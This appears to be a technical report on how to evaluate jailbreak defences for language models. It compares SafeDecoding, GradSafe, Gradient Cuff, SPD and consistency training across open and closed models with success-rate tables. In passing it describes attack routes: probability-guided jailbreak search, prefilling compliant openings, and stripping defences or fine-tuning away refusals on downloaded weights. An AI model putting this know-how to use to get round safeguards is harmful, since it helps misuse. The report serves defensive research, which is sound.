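Anthropic has also withdrawn the ordinary sampling settings from newer models. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service through which customers can use Claude, states that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-k or nucleus sampling settings and that OpenRouter ignores them. An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero through OpenRouter may wrongly believe the answers come from greedy decoding. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* say that it removed these settings from its Python software in August 2026. Anthropic's *Release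 notes* imply that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them.

OpenAI lists no request setting for hidden states, gradients or altered embeddings, and Anthropic and Google do not offer these to ordinary customers either. Outsiders therefore cannot run GradSafe, Gradient Cuff or TrajGuard on the internals of these companies' closed models. They can run SPD only in its reduced form, and only on models that still return probabilities.

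### Why providers restrict token probabilities

OpenAI's reference page doesn't explain its limit of 20 tokens, but research on token probabilities suggests several reasons, one of which is that these probabilities help attackers. The experiment that left out Claude used an attack that searches for a jailbreak by checking whether each change to the prompt makes a compliant opening more likely. An attacker with log-probabilities can see how close the model came to complying, rather than usually seeing only that it refused.

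Probabilities can also reveal private information. Candogan and colleagues cite Morris and colleagues, who reconstructed a model's input from its output vector, and Shi and colleagues, who used token probabilities to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. The first method could expose confidential instructions that a company puts before a user's prompt, and the second could provide evidence against a developer in a dispute over its training data.

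Full logits would also reveal something about the model's design. A model typically computes them by multiplying its last hidden state by a fixed matrix. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the 128,000 logits can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. A customer who collected full logits for enough prompts could work out the size of the hidden state and learn much about the matrix. A list of 20 tokens per position reveals much less, which may be why providers that return probabilities keep the list short.

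Prefilling carries a more direct risk because a customer can start the model's reply with the agreeable opening that many jailbreaks try to get from the model.

A public interface gives defenders and attackers the same access, so any signal that lets an outside evaluator test a defence is also available to attackers.

### Testing a reduced version of the defence

An evaluator can sometimes adapt a defence to whatever the interface returns. Candogan and colleagues adapted SPD to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, for which OpenAI then returned the five most likely tokens at each position. Their reduced version gives the classifier 125 numbers per prompt rather than 250.

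Each model had its own classifier, trained using 195 successful attacks for GPT-3.5, 180 for GPT-4o-mini and 15 for GPT-4. The test sets also contained only successful attacks. The reduced version was also run on Llama 2 and Vicuna, where it can be compared with the full one.

| Model | Version of SPD | Attacks in the test | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Full | 1,100 | 99.8% | Under 0.1% |
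| Llama 2 | Reduced | 1,100 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Vicuna | Full | 875 | 93.7% | 11.8% |
| Vicuna | Reduced | 875 | 78.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Reduced | 250 | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | Reduced | 40 | 85.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reduced | 500 | 91.2% | 13.3% |

These results show that a few token probabilities from a closed model can be enough to detect many attacks, but not how well the full version would work. Candogan and colleagues describe the loss from using fewer probabilities as slight, which is true for Llama 2, but on Vicuna the share of attacks that SPD missed rose from 6% to 21%. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the full version on GPT-4, so outsiders can't tell whether its loss is closer to Llama 2's or Vicuna's.

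The GPT-4 result also rests on only 40 attacks. SPD caught 34 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 93%. It caught all 25 AutoDAN attacks but only nine of the 15 GCG attacks. One version of SmoothLLM caught all 15 GCG attacks but only four of the AutoDAN attacks. That version blocked only three of the 200 harmless prompts, while SPD blocked 19. SPD caught more attacks overall, but an operator that cared mostly about false positives might reasonably have chosen SmoothLLM.

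Much of this test can no longer be repeated. OpenAI announced a shutdown date of September 2024 for the version of GPT-3.5 in the experiment, and lists 23 October 2026 for GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini has no announced date. If it still returns log-probabilities, an evaluator could repeat the GPT-4o-mini part of the test with up to 20 tokens per position. Feeding the returned log-probabilities to the classifier without rescaling them would also be worth trying. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 that answers without a reasoning trace, so a good result on it would be weak evidence about a current flagship model.

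### Relying on the developer's own tests

The developer of a closed model can run the full version of any white-box defence on it. The examples closest to real use are Anthropic's test of its probe on Claude and Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini, both published in 2026. A developer can separate the effect of a probe from that of the model's training by sending the same prompts with the probe on and off. It can also measure false positives on real traffic, while an outsider has to use public collections of harmless prompts.

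Both companies chose classifiers that read hidden states, probably in large part because these need so little compute. Their work is good evidence that running a probe is practical for a large commercial service. It is much weaker evidence on whether SafeDecoding or GradSafe would work on Claude or Gemini, since a model's hidden states could be informative even if its gradients or first-token probabilities were less useful.

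The main weakness is that the developer chooses the attacks, the threshold and which results to publish. Even an honest developer may stop looking for attacks too early, and outsiders would struggle to detect this because they cannot rerun the test.

### Attacking the finished product

An outside evaluator can send attacks to the finished product and count the harmful answers. This test matters most to the public because it covers the model's training, every filter and the settings the company uses. If an attack works, the evaluator has found a weakness in the product. A failed attack is harder to interpret because any of these layers could have stopped it.

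The evaluator may get some hints about which layer was responsible. An ordinary refusal suggests the model's training, while an answer that breaks off halfway suggests a monitor, but neither is conclusive. A model can stop by itself, and a company can make its filter return a message that looks like an ordinary refusal. Even if the evaluator is sure that a monitor stopped the answer, they can't tell from the interruption whether the monitor was reading text or hidden states. Reasoning traces would help, but Claude Opus 5 returns an empty reasoning field unless the customer asks for a summary.

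An evaluator can isolate one layer of defence only when the company provides a switch for it. For example, OpenAI's chat interface has an optional moderation setting that can either score the prompt and answer or block them. An evaluator could send the same attacks in both modes and attribute the difference to this filter. This would be a useful test of one text-based defence, but it would not work for defences without a public switch, and a defence inside the model is unlikely to have one.

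The product can also change between tests. OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting, which was meant to make repeated requests return the same answer but was never guaranteed to work. Companies also retire models. Anthropic withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, though researchers can apply for continued access through its External Researcher Access Program. An evaluator who wants to compare two sets of results should collect them close together in time and record the dates and exact model names.

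### Getting deeper access for outside evaluators

Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider run code on a model but not copy it. This would solve most of these problems. The developer could run the evaluator's program on its own servers and return only one verdict per prompt for SPD, or one score for GradSafe, without sending the logits or hidden states. That would reveal far less about the model than a public interface that returned logits.

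For such a test, the evaluator should ask the developer for the specific operations the defence needs. SafeDecoding requires the most access, because the developer would have to fine-tune a copy of the model and let the evaluator's program choose tokens. In every case, the evaluator also needs to switch off the product's existing filters, which may otherwise block most of the attacks before the new defence acts.

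Outside evaluators have rarely had this kind of access. Charnock and colleagues found that many can only send queries. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company. This would help test white-box defences only if the evaluators could read the model's internals or run their own code on it, and working inside the company does not guarantee either. An embedded evaluator might spend the time reviewing documents and test results, which is valuable for other reasons but would not test a defence. Readers of an embedded evaluator's report should check which operations the evaluator could carry out and whether the company could block publication of the results.

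### Building an open replica

If a company has described its defence in enough detail, outsiders can build something similar from open-weight models. To imitate Anthropic's system, for instance, an evaluator could train a linear probe on an open-weight model's hidden states and add a small language model as the second classifier. The evaluator could set the probe's threshold to pass about 5.5% of harmless prompts to the second classifier, close to the share of traffic Anthropic reported.

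With a replica, the evaluator can run the same attacks with no defence, with the probe alone, with the second classifier alone and with both. Comparing the results would show how much each part contributes and whether they miss the same attacks. Other researchers could repeat the work and try changes that a company would not allow on a live product.

The replica's numbers do not transfer directly to the original. The company's training data is probably larger and closer to real misuse, and its model has different hidden states. The thresholds are also hard to compare, because 5.5% of a public collection of harmless prompts is not the same as 5.5% of Claude's traffic. A replica is more useful for questions about the design, such as whether a probe still helps when the attacker writes the request in a cipher. If the replica fails on such attacks, the company has a good reason to try them on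 its own system, but outsiders cannot infer from a success that the company's version would also stop them.

### Protecting a hosted model or a released one

A test on an open-weight model can represent either of two situations, and a good result in one may be no evidence about the other.

In the first situation, the evaluator wants to know whether a defence would protect a hosted model, which users can reach only through a company's servers. The company runs the defence, and users cannot turn it off. If the hosted model is closed, the evaluator tests an open-weight model instead and has to argue that the two are similar enough for the result to apply to the hosted model.

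In the second situation, the evaluator wants to know whether the defence protects an open-weight model after its release. None of the five defences examined here can protect the model from an attacker who has a copy of the weights. All five run as extra steps around or during the model's calculations, and the attacker can leave those steps out. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Gradient Cuff lowered the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 23.7% to 14.8%. An attacker running their own copy can get the 23.7% rate by not installing Gradient Cuff, and could probably get a higher one by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing, without any jailbreak.

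Many companies also host open-weight models for customers who cannot switch off the company's defence, so the benchmark result is relevant to a company that offers Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gradient Cuff. However, an attacker can download the same weights and practise on them without the company noticing. The attacker may not know the company's threshold or the exact version of its defence, but will know far more about the model than someone attacking Claude through prompts. The company's evaluator should therefore give the test attacker full access to the weights, even though customers see only text.

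When an attacker has a model's weights, the evaluator needs to test protections built into the weights, such as safety training, and measure how much data and computing time it takes to remove those protections.

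## Choosing the models to test on

The choice of open-weight models to test on affects how well a white-box defence appears to work, and sometimes which of several defences scores highest.

### SafeDecoding on five models

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding, which raises the probability of refusal words at the start of an answer, on five models of about seven billion parameters. They used GCG, AutoDAN, DeepInception, PAIR (in which a second language model rewrites the request), and SAP30 and Template (two collections of ready-made jailbreak prompts). The table shows the attack success rate in per cent, without and then with SafeDecoding. The last row averages the six attacks.

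| Attack | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Guanaco | Falcon | Dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32 → 0 | 100 → 4 | 98 → 18 | 90* → 8 | 96 → 24* |
| AutoDAN | 2 → 0 | 88 → 0 | 98 → 10 | 82 → 0 | 98 → 40* |
| PAIR | 18 → 4 | 88 → 4 | 72 → 6 | 72 → 12 | 82 → 64* |
| DeepInception | 10 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 96 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| SAP30 | 0 → 0 | 83 → 9 | 80 → 16 | 88 → 7 | 89 → 65 |
| Template | 0 → 0 | 40 → 5 | 59 → 4 | 62 → 8 | 89 → 44 |
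| Average | 10.3 → 0.7 | 83.2 → 3.7 | 84.5 → 9.3 | 81.7 → 5.8 | 92.3 → 56.2 |

\* Attacks prepared on Llama 2.

On Vicuna, GCG succeeded every time without SafeDecoding and 4% of the time with it. On Llama 2, three of the six attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time without it, so there was almost nothing to reduce. AutoDAN's 2% was one success in 50 harmful requests, so the fall to 0% with SafeDecoding could easily be chance. These three results are no evidence either way about whether SafeDecoding works on Llama 2.

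Some of Llama 2's resistance may come from its instructions rather than its training. In these tests, Llama 2's system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) told it not to give harmful, unethical or illegal content. Vicuna's system prompt asked only for helpful, detailed and polite answers, and Falcon had none. Xu and colleagues note that system prompts can strongly affect both attacks and defences. An evaluator is therefore choosing a system prompt as well as a model, and should report both. Rerunning Llama 2 without the safety instructions would be an easy way to check whether more attacks then succeed, which would give a defence more to prevent.

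More than half of the attacks on Dolphin, the uncensored model, still succeeded with SafeDecoding switched on, and DeepInception succeeded every time. The improvements are uncertain too. On Dolphin, the asterisks appear only on results with the defence, so if the published table is right, GCG's fall from 96% to 24% compares two different sets of attacks, the second of which was prepared on another model. Some of the fall may come from the second set being weaker. The ready-made prompts avoid this problem, and their success rates fell from 89% to 65% for SAP30 and from 89% to 44% for Template.

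A defence can also degrade answers to ordinary users more on one model than on another. Xu and colleagues compared SafeDecoding with Self-Examination, which prompts the model to check whether its own answer is harmful and, if so, replaces the answer with a refusal. Self-Examination lowered the score for following instructions from 6.70 to 6.48 out of ten on Vicuna, but from 6.38 to 1.31 on Llama 2, probably because Llama 2 repeatedly misclassified its own harmless answers as harmful. An evaluator who had tested only on Vicuna would have concluded that Self-Examination barely affects how well a model follows instructions.

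### Thirteen defences on two models

Wang and colleagues ran their benchmark on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and repeated it on Vicuna-13B in an appendix. It has 13 entries, because some of the nine defences come in two versions, such as one that reads prompts and one that also reads answers. Undefended Vicuna was much easier to attack. The nine attacks succeeded 62.3% of the time on average, compared with 23.7% on Llama 3. (The paper prints 64.9% for Vicuna, but its nine individual results average 62.3%.)

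Ranking the 13 entries by average attack success rate gives a similar order on both models. Spearman's rank correlation measures this similarity. It is 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of entries, and d is the difference between an entry's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 44, so ρ is 1 − 264/2,184, or about 0.88. GuardReasoner, a language model that reasons about a prompt before judging it, ranks first on both models.

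The two defences that use the protected model's internals change rank the most. Gradient Cuff falls from fourth on Llama 3 to eighth on Vicuna, and GradSafe falls from ninth to last. The correlation among the other 11 entries is 0.98.

Three of the attacks used identical prompts on both models, so comparing their results shows whether the detectors themselves changed. The table gives each detector's pass rate (the share of attacks it let through), first on Llama 3 and then on Vicuna. For comparison, it also includes WildGuard, a language model trained to classify harmful text, in the version that reads only prompts.

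| Detector | 1,000 jailbreaks collected online | 315 prompts in Bengali | 600 multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 3.3%, 3.3% | 79.7%, 79.7% | 75.7%, 75.7% |
| GradSafe | 59.9%, 99.4% | 91.7%, 100% | 86.3%, 100% |
| Gradient Cuff | 5.8%, 35.1% | 14.9%, 0% | 64.8%, 80.5% |

WildGuard's pass rates are identical across the models because it doesn't use any information from the model it protects. GradSafe blocked about 40% of the jailbreaks collected online when it used Llama 3's gradients, and almost none when it used Vicuna's. Wang and colleagues think both gradient-based defences did worse with Vicuna because its safety training is weaker, since these methods rely on how the protected model reacts to a harmful prompt. That is plausible, but a threshold that suits Llama 3 and not Vicuna could produce the same pattern. An evaluator should use harmless prompts to set a separate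 threshold for each model before attributing the difference to safety training.

Gradient Cuff blocked every Bengali prompt on Vicuna. This could mean that it detects harmful prompts perfectly, or that it blocks almost anything in Bengali. Only a test with harmless Bengali prompts could rule out the second explanation.

Gradient Cuff's fall in the ranking also depends heavily on one attack. X-Teaming, in which several language models plan a conversation that leads towards a harmful answer, succeeded 64% of the time against Gradient Cuff on Llama 3 and at least 85% against every other entry. Gradient Cuff had no such advantage on Vicuna. Without X-Teaming in the averages, Gradient Cuff ranks eighth on both models, but GradSafe still drops from tenth to last. The pass rates suggest that white-box defences depend more on the model than text filters do, but the benchmark includes only two models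 and two gradient-based defences, too few to establish this in general.

### Two training-time defences on five reasoning models

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two defences on newer models. Both are training-time defences, which change the model's parameters before release and add no steps when it answers, so they belong to a different class from SafeDecoding or GradSafe. The comparison is still useful here because it covers five reasoning models from four developers.

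Both methods start from pairs of prompts, each containing a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. The aim is for the model to react to the jailbreak as it would to the plain request.

- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) records the original model's reasoning and answer to the plain request, then trains the model to produce the same text for the jailbreak.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) works on hidden states. The last few tokens before the model starts writing, typically about six, are formatting marks that are the same for both prompts. At each of these tokens and at every layer, ACT measures the squared distance between the hidden state for the jailbreak and the original model's hidden state for the plain request, and trains the model to make the total smaller.

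Shah and colleagues trained each model on about 100 pairs, plus 100 harmless prompts to limit the damage to ordinary answers. They then tested it with jailbreaks for requests that were not used in training. The table gives attack success rates, with 95% confidence intervals for the two defences.

| Model | No defence | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 4.5% (1.8–10.8) |
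| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 18.4% (12.0–27.2) | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 51.0% (41.3–60.7) | 2.4% (0.7–7.7) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 14.3% (8.7–22.6) | 11.2% (6.4–19.0) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 1.0% (0.2–5.5) |

ACT was clearly better on the two Qwen3 models, where the intervals are far apart. BCT had the lower jailbreak success rate on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning, although Shah and colleagues describe ACT's rate as "uniformly lower". The intervals overlap on these last two models, so the jailbreak results do not establish that the better defence varies by model.

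The evidence of a change is better when other side effects and attacks are included. On GPT-OSS-20B, ACT lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 83.1% to 75.2%, while BCT lowered it only to 80.7%. BCT looks like the better choice for that model, since there was no clear difference in safety. On Qwen3-8B, ACT's large safety advantage could easily justify its extra loss of about four points. Shah and colleagues also tested both methods against prompt injection. On one benchmark of fixed attacks, the attacks succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B 29.6% of the time with ACT and 4.4% with BCT. Both rates were below 1% on Qwen3-8B.

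### Selection criteria

**Undefended attack success rate.** A low starting rate makes a defence expensive to test. Suppose the rate is p without the defence and q with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs roughly this many attacks for each condition:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

If a defence halves the success rate from 60% to 30%, about 40 attacks per condition are enough to detect the change. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430, and a fall from 2% to 1% about 2,300. These figures assume different prompts in each condition. Using the same prompts in both usually reduces the number needed, but lower starting rates still require more attacks.

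If an attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time without a defence, there is plenty of room for improvement, but the attack may be too strong for a real improvement to show. On Llama 3, X-Teaming succeeded 91% of the time without a defence and at least 85% of the time against 12 of the 13 entries in the benchmark, including several that sharply reduced the success of weaker attacks. A reasonable working range for the success rate without a defence is about 20% to 90% for most of the attacks in a test.

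This range applies to a model and an attack together. GPT-OSS-20B resisted most of the fixed jailbreaks in Shah and colleagues' test, but an attacker program trained against it succeeded on 94% of requests when allowed up to 40 attempts at each. An evaluator can add a stronger attack instead of dropping a model with strong safety training.

**Developers and architectures.** Models with different names can be closely related. Four of the five models in the SafeDecoding experiments (Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Dolphin) come from the Llama family, so the results cover only two basic designs. An evaluator should count the distinct base models as well as the candidates.

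Testing on only one model family can make a method look much more general than it is. Shah and colleagues tried to reproduce ACT's effect without training, by adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden states while it wrote. On both Qwen3 models, adding the vector made the original model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it made the ACT-trained model comply. The effect was only partial on the models from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, though more tuning might have improved it.

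Defences that read hidden states also have to be set up again for each model. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the layers that best reveal whether a prompt is safe vary between models, and even between prompts on the same model. An evaluator who copies the layer numbers from a paper on Llama 2 to another model may be testing a badly configured defence.

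**Two sizes from one family.** Without a defence, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate on the two Qwen3 models in Shah and colleagues' test (62.6% and 63.2%). After BCT, the rate was 18.4% on the larger model and 51.0% on the smaller one, a gap that the undefended rates did not predict. Models from the same family usually share much of their design and training data, so a gap between them is easier to attribute to size than a gap between, say, Qwen3-1.7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Two sizes are too few to predict how a much larger model would behave.

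**Weak and strong safety training.** A model with strong safety training is closer to what a company would release. Testing on a weakly trained one shows how well a defence works when the model's own training adds little protection. Defences such as SafeDecoding and Gradient Cuff rely on the model's own tendency to refuse, so they might stop working if that tendency is too weak.

An evaluator can get a rough measure of a model's safety training by sending it harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Xu and colleagues did this, Llama 2 complied with none of the requests, Vicuna with 8%, Guanaco with 28%, Falcon with 80% and Dolphin with 90%. This measure does not predict how well a defence will work. For example, Falcon and Dolphin had similar compliance rates, but SafeDecoding lowered the average attack success rate to 5.8% on Falcon and only to 56.2% on Dolphin. One possible reason is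 that SafeDecoding learns from the model's own refusals, and Dolphin rarely refuses.

Reasoning models write out a trace before the answer, which can break a defence's assumptions about where a refusal appears and can also change which defence is better. Shah and colleagues found ACT more effective than BCT against jailbreaks on Qwen3, whereas they report that earlier work on Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found BCT slightly more effective. The two teams applied ACT somewhat differently, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

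A reasoning model also allows a test that is impossible on other models. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended model's reasoning with a trace in which the undefended model had decided to comply. Models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, but most of those trained with BCT followed the inserted trace. If a model has several reasoning levels, as GPT-OSS-20B does, the evaluator should use the same level with and without the defence.

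**A recent release and an older model.** Developers change their safety training from one generation to the next, so a defence that works on a model from 2023 may add little to a current one or interfere with it. But new papers still often use old models. In a June 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested a new detector on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. None of these writes out its reasoning before answering, and the largest has eight billion parameters.

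Keeping one old model in the test set lets evaluators compare their results with published ones. If an evaluator's SafeDecoding results on Vicuna-7B are far from the published ones, the first thing to check is the evaluator's own code. The comparison only holds if the model version, system prompt and rule for judging answers are the same. An old model can also save work because evaluators can reuse published attacks, such as those released by Xu and colleagues. One old model is enough for these purposes, and using four leaves little evidence about current systems.

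The evaluator should check that the model's licence allows modification and redistribution, because SafeDecoding requires a fine-tuned copy of the model and other researchers may need that copy to repeat the test. If a company is paying for the work, the licence should also permit commercial use.

GradSafe is the hardest of the defences to run on a large model, because full gradients double the memory needed. Storing hidden states for a few layers adds little memory by comparison, and Gradient Cuff mainly adds running time.

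The difficulty is greatest with mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This keeps the calculation fast, but the computer normally has to hold every expert in memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need 2,000 gigabytes for its weights at two bytes each, and up to another 2,000 for full gradients, even if each token used only 3% of the parameters. Compressing the weights reduces the memory they need but may change the gradients, so the evaluator should first check the defence on a smaller, uncompressed model.

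GradSafe also has a problem with mixture-of-experts models. An expert that processes none of a prompt's tokens has a gradient of zero, and cosine similarity with a zero vector is undefined because the formula divides by the vector's magnitude. Two harmful prompts may also use different experts. An evaluator could restrict GradSafe to the parameters that every token uses, but would then be testing a modified method and should describe it as one.

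Preparing attacks can take more compute than running the defence. Wang and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps per harmful request with a batch size of 512, or about 256,000 candidate prompts per request and 25.6 million for all 100 requests. GCG tailors its prompts to one model, so each additional model requires another search.

### Five models for a laboratory with eight GPUs

A laboratory with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs that wants to compare SafeDecoding, GradSafe and a hidden-state detector could choose the following five models. The undefended rates for the first four come from Shah and colleagues' fixed jailbreaks. The rate for Vicuna is the average from the SafeDecoding experiments, which used different attacks and a different judge, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

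| Model | Developer | Published undefended rate | Main purpose in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 62.6% | Reasoning model with plenty of room for improvement |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Alibaba | 63.2% | Smaller model from the same family |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 12.2% | Strong safety training and mixture of experts |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Google | 73.5% | Newest of the five, from another developer |
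| Vicuna-7B | LMSYS | 83.2% | Older model with many published results |

Qwen3-8B would be the main model. Its undefended rate is well inside the useful range, and it is small enough for the laboratory to repeat experiments when something goes wrong. Adding Qwen3-1.7B takes little extra work, and a large difference between the two models would suggest that the results may not apply to other sizes.

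GPT-OSS-20B is the hardest of the five to attack with fixed prompts, so the laboratory should plan for a stronger attack or many more attempts. It has about 21 billion parameters, which is small for a mixture-of-experts model, so the laboratory can cheaply test whether GradSafe can work on such models before paying for larger hardware.

Gemma-4-E4B adds a third developer and a recent design. If a newer model of similar size is available when the work begins, the laboratory should use that instead. Vicuna-7B is outdated, but it lets the laboratory check its results directly against those in SafeDecoding. It also derives from Llama 2, so the set needs no separate model to represent the Llama family.

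Six GPUs would have enough memory to run all five models at once, leaving two for the judge and for language models that help prepare attacks. Qwen3-8B needs about 16 gigabytes for its weights and 32 with full gradients, and Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-1.7B need less. Gemma's "E4B" refers to an effective size of four billion parameters. The full model is larger but should also fit on one GPU. GPT-OSS-20B needs about 42 gigabytes uncompressed and 84 with full gradients, so it would have to be split across two GPUs for GradSafe.

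The set's main weakness is that its models are probably far smaller than the large companies' flagship models. A laboratory that mainly wants to learn about large closed models could replace Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B, which would still form a pair with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B needs about 128 gigabytes with full gradients, or two GPUs. The set also has no uncensored model. If the laboratory expects a defence to work on models without safety training, Dolphin would be a better fifth model than Vicuna, though it has fewer published results for comparison.

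### Fixing the set before testing the defences

An evaluator who chooses the models after seeing the results can make almost any defence look good. In Shah and colleagues' data, ACT is far ahead of BCT on the two Qwen3 models, but BCT reduces successful attacks to zero on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning. An evaluator could report either pair alone and favour a different defence using only true figures. Shah and colleagues published results for all five models. Xu and colleagues did too, although their poor results on Dolphin appear only in an appendix.

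Before it runs any defence, the laboratory should therefore list the models it will test on. The list should give each model's exact version, system prompt and reasoning level, and the reason for including it. A public, dated copy would let readers confirm that nobody changed the list later.

The laboratory has to run some attacks to measure the undefended success rate before it fixes the list of models. It can do this in a pilot with every defence switched off. The main test should use new prompts and measure the undefended rate again. If attacks happened to succeed unusually often on a model during the pilot, they will probably succeed less often in the main test even without a defence, and reusing the pilot figure would make that drop look like an effect of the defence.

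The plan also needs a rule for models that will not run with the defence's code. For example, the laboratory could name one substitute in advance and use it only in that case. It should still report the failure, since a defence that cannot run on a common type of model is less useful. If the defence runs on a model but performs badly, that model has to stay in the results.

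## Running the comparison and measuring it

After the evaluator has fixed the list of models, the comparison has seven steps.

1. Reproduce a published result for each defence on a model its authors used.
2. Choose thresholds and layers again for each new model, on data kept apart from the test.
3. Fix the chat template, system prompt, numerical precision, sampling settings and answer length.
4. Run every attack on the undefended model.
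5. Send the same attacks to every defence.
6. Send harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous.
7. Record time and memory.

### Reproducing a published result

Running each defence first on a model its authors tested helps to rule out mistakes in the evaluator's code. For SafeDecoding, a good result to reproduce is the one for GCG on Vicuna-7B, where Xu and colleagues report that the defence cut the attack success rate from 100% to 4%. They published their attack prompts, so the evaluator does not need to repeat GCG's search.

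The evaluator should reproduce the 100% attack success rate on the undefended model before trying to reproduce the 4% with the defence. If only 60% of the attacks succeed on the undefended model, the defence can't be the cause. GCG's strings depend on the exact tokens around them, so a small difference in formatting could explain the gap.

Published results for the same defence can differ widely. Zhang and colleagues found that GradSafe detected 71% of GCG attacks, but it detected only 23% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used Llama 2, as the GradSafe paper did, and reset the threshold themselves. Wang and colleagues used Llama 3. The results for Gradient Cuff were much closer, at 90% and 86%. An evaluator who measured 23% on a new model would struggle to interpret it without first roughly reproducing the published result on Llama 2.

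### Setting thresholds and layers for each model

A detector's scores can be much higher on one model than on another, so each model needs its own threshold. The evaluator should choose each threshold on a calibration set and not use the test set until every setting is final.

Zhang and colleagues scored 200 harmless prompts with each detector and set the threshold to block 5% of them, or ten prompts. In the test, the false positive rates of four existing detectors on Llama 2 ranged from 3% to 9%. Some of this spread is due to chance. With 200 calibration prompts, the true rate will typically miss a 5% target by about 1.5 percentage points, and with 2,000 prompts by about 0.5. A detector that blocks 9% of harmless prompts has an advantage in catching attacks over one that blocks 3%, so the evaluator should report the false positive rate measured in the test rather than the target.

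The two sets must also contain different harmful requests. Researchers often build several attacks from the same list of requests, and if they calibrate on one attack and test on another, they tune the detector on requests it will see again. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this when they compared warning signals in *TERM*, a paper on a defence that adjusts hidden states. They divided their prompts into five groups, keeping prompts with the same underlying question together, then set each threshold on the harmless prompts in four groups and tested it on the fifth.

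Calibration data can also guide the choice of layer, but the result depends on which harmless prompts the data contains. Dang and colleagues scored a signal at each layer by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Many layers scored close to 1 when the harmless prompts were school maths problems. Many of the same layers fell to around 0.5 when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, so the signal may have been separating maths from everything else. Harmless calibration prompts should therefore resemble the requests real users will send.

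### Fixing the settings

A chat template is the set of markers a program puts around each turn of a conversation. Developers train a chat model on a particular template, and using a different one can weaken its refusals or garble its answers. For SafeDecoding, the template also determines which tokens come first. If the template leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may write the marker itself, which will use up one of SafeDecoding's two tokens.

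The system prompt should be the same with and without the defence, unless the defence works by changing it. Numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number, should also stay the same. Compressing a model's weights from 16 bits each to 4 saves memory but changes its logits and gradients, so a threshold chosen at one precision may not suit the other.

Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt and makes a test easier to repeat. But if the product samples its answers, an attacker can resend the same prompt until it works. The evaluator should then sample the same number of answers per prompt for every defence and report both the share of answers that are harmful and the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer.

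The token limit for answers has to be high enough for harmful content to appear. If SafeDecoding makes a model refuse in its first sentence and the model then complies in its third, a limit of 20 tokens will make the answer look safe. With a reasoning model, the reasoning trace may use up the whole limit before the answer begins.

An evaluator should publish the settings used, as well as stating that they were the same for every defence. For their comparison of warning signals, Dang and colleagues list 16-bit precision, one prompt at a time, greedy decoding and a limit of 32 tokens. That limit is reasonable for studying how early an alarm goes off, but would be too low for judging whether an answer is harmful.

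### Sending the same prompts to every defence

The undefended baseline should come from the same program as the defended results, with only the defence switched off. An evaluator can check this by giving the defence a setting that should do nothing. For example, SafeDecoding applied to zero tokens should produce exactly the same text as the original model under greedy decoding. If the text differs, the program is changing something besides the defence.

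Every defence should then face the same attack prompts. Six of the nine attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues used the same prompts throughout, while the other three searched for new ones against each defence. One of those three was TAP, in which a language model writes several versions of a request and develops the most promising. On Vicuna-13B, TAP succeeded 53% of the time with no defence and 83% with Perplexity Filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. Perplexity Filter had let every TAP prompt through, so it can't have caused the rise. The two searches may have found prompts of different quality, or the settings may have differed. Attacks that repeat the search for each defence are valuable tests, but their results belong in a separate table.

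Using the same prompts also lets the evaluator compare outcomes one prompt at a time. Dang and colleagues did this with 650 attacks on Qwen3-14B. TERM stopped 103 attacks that had succeeded on the undefended model, but 56 that had failed now succeeded. The totals alone would have shown only 47 fewer successful attacks. Among 550 harmless prompts, TERM removed nine refusals and added 33.

The main measures are as follows.

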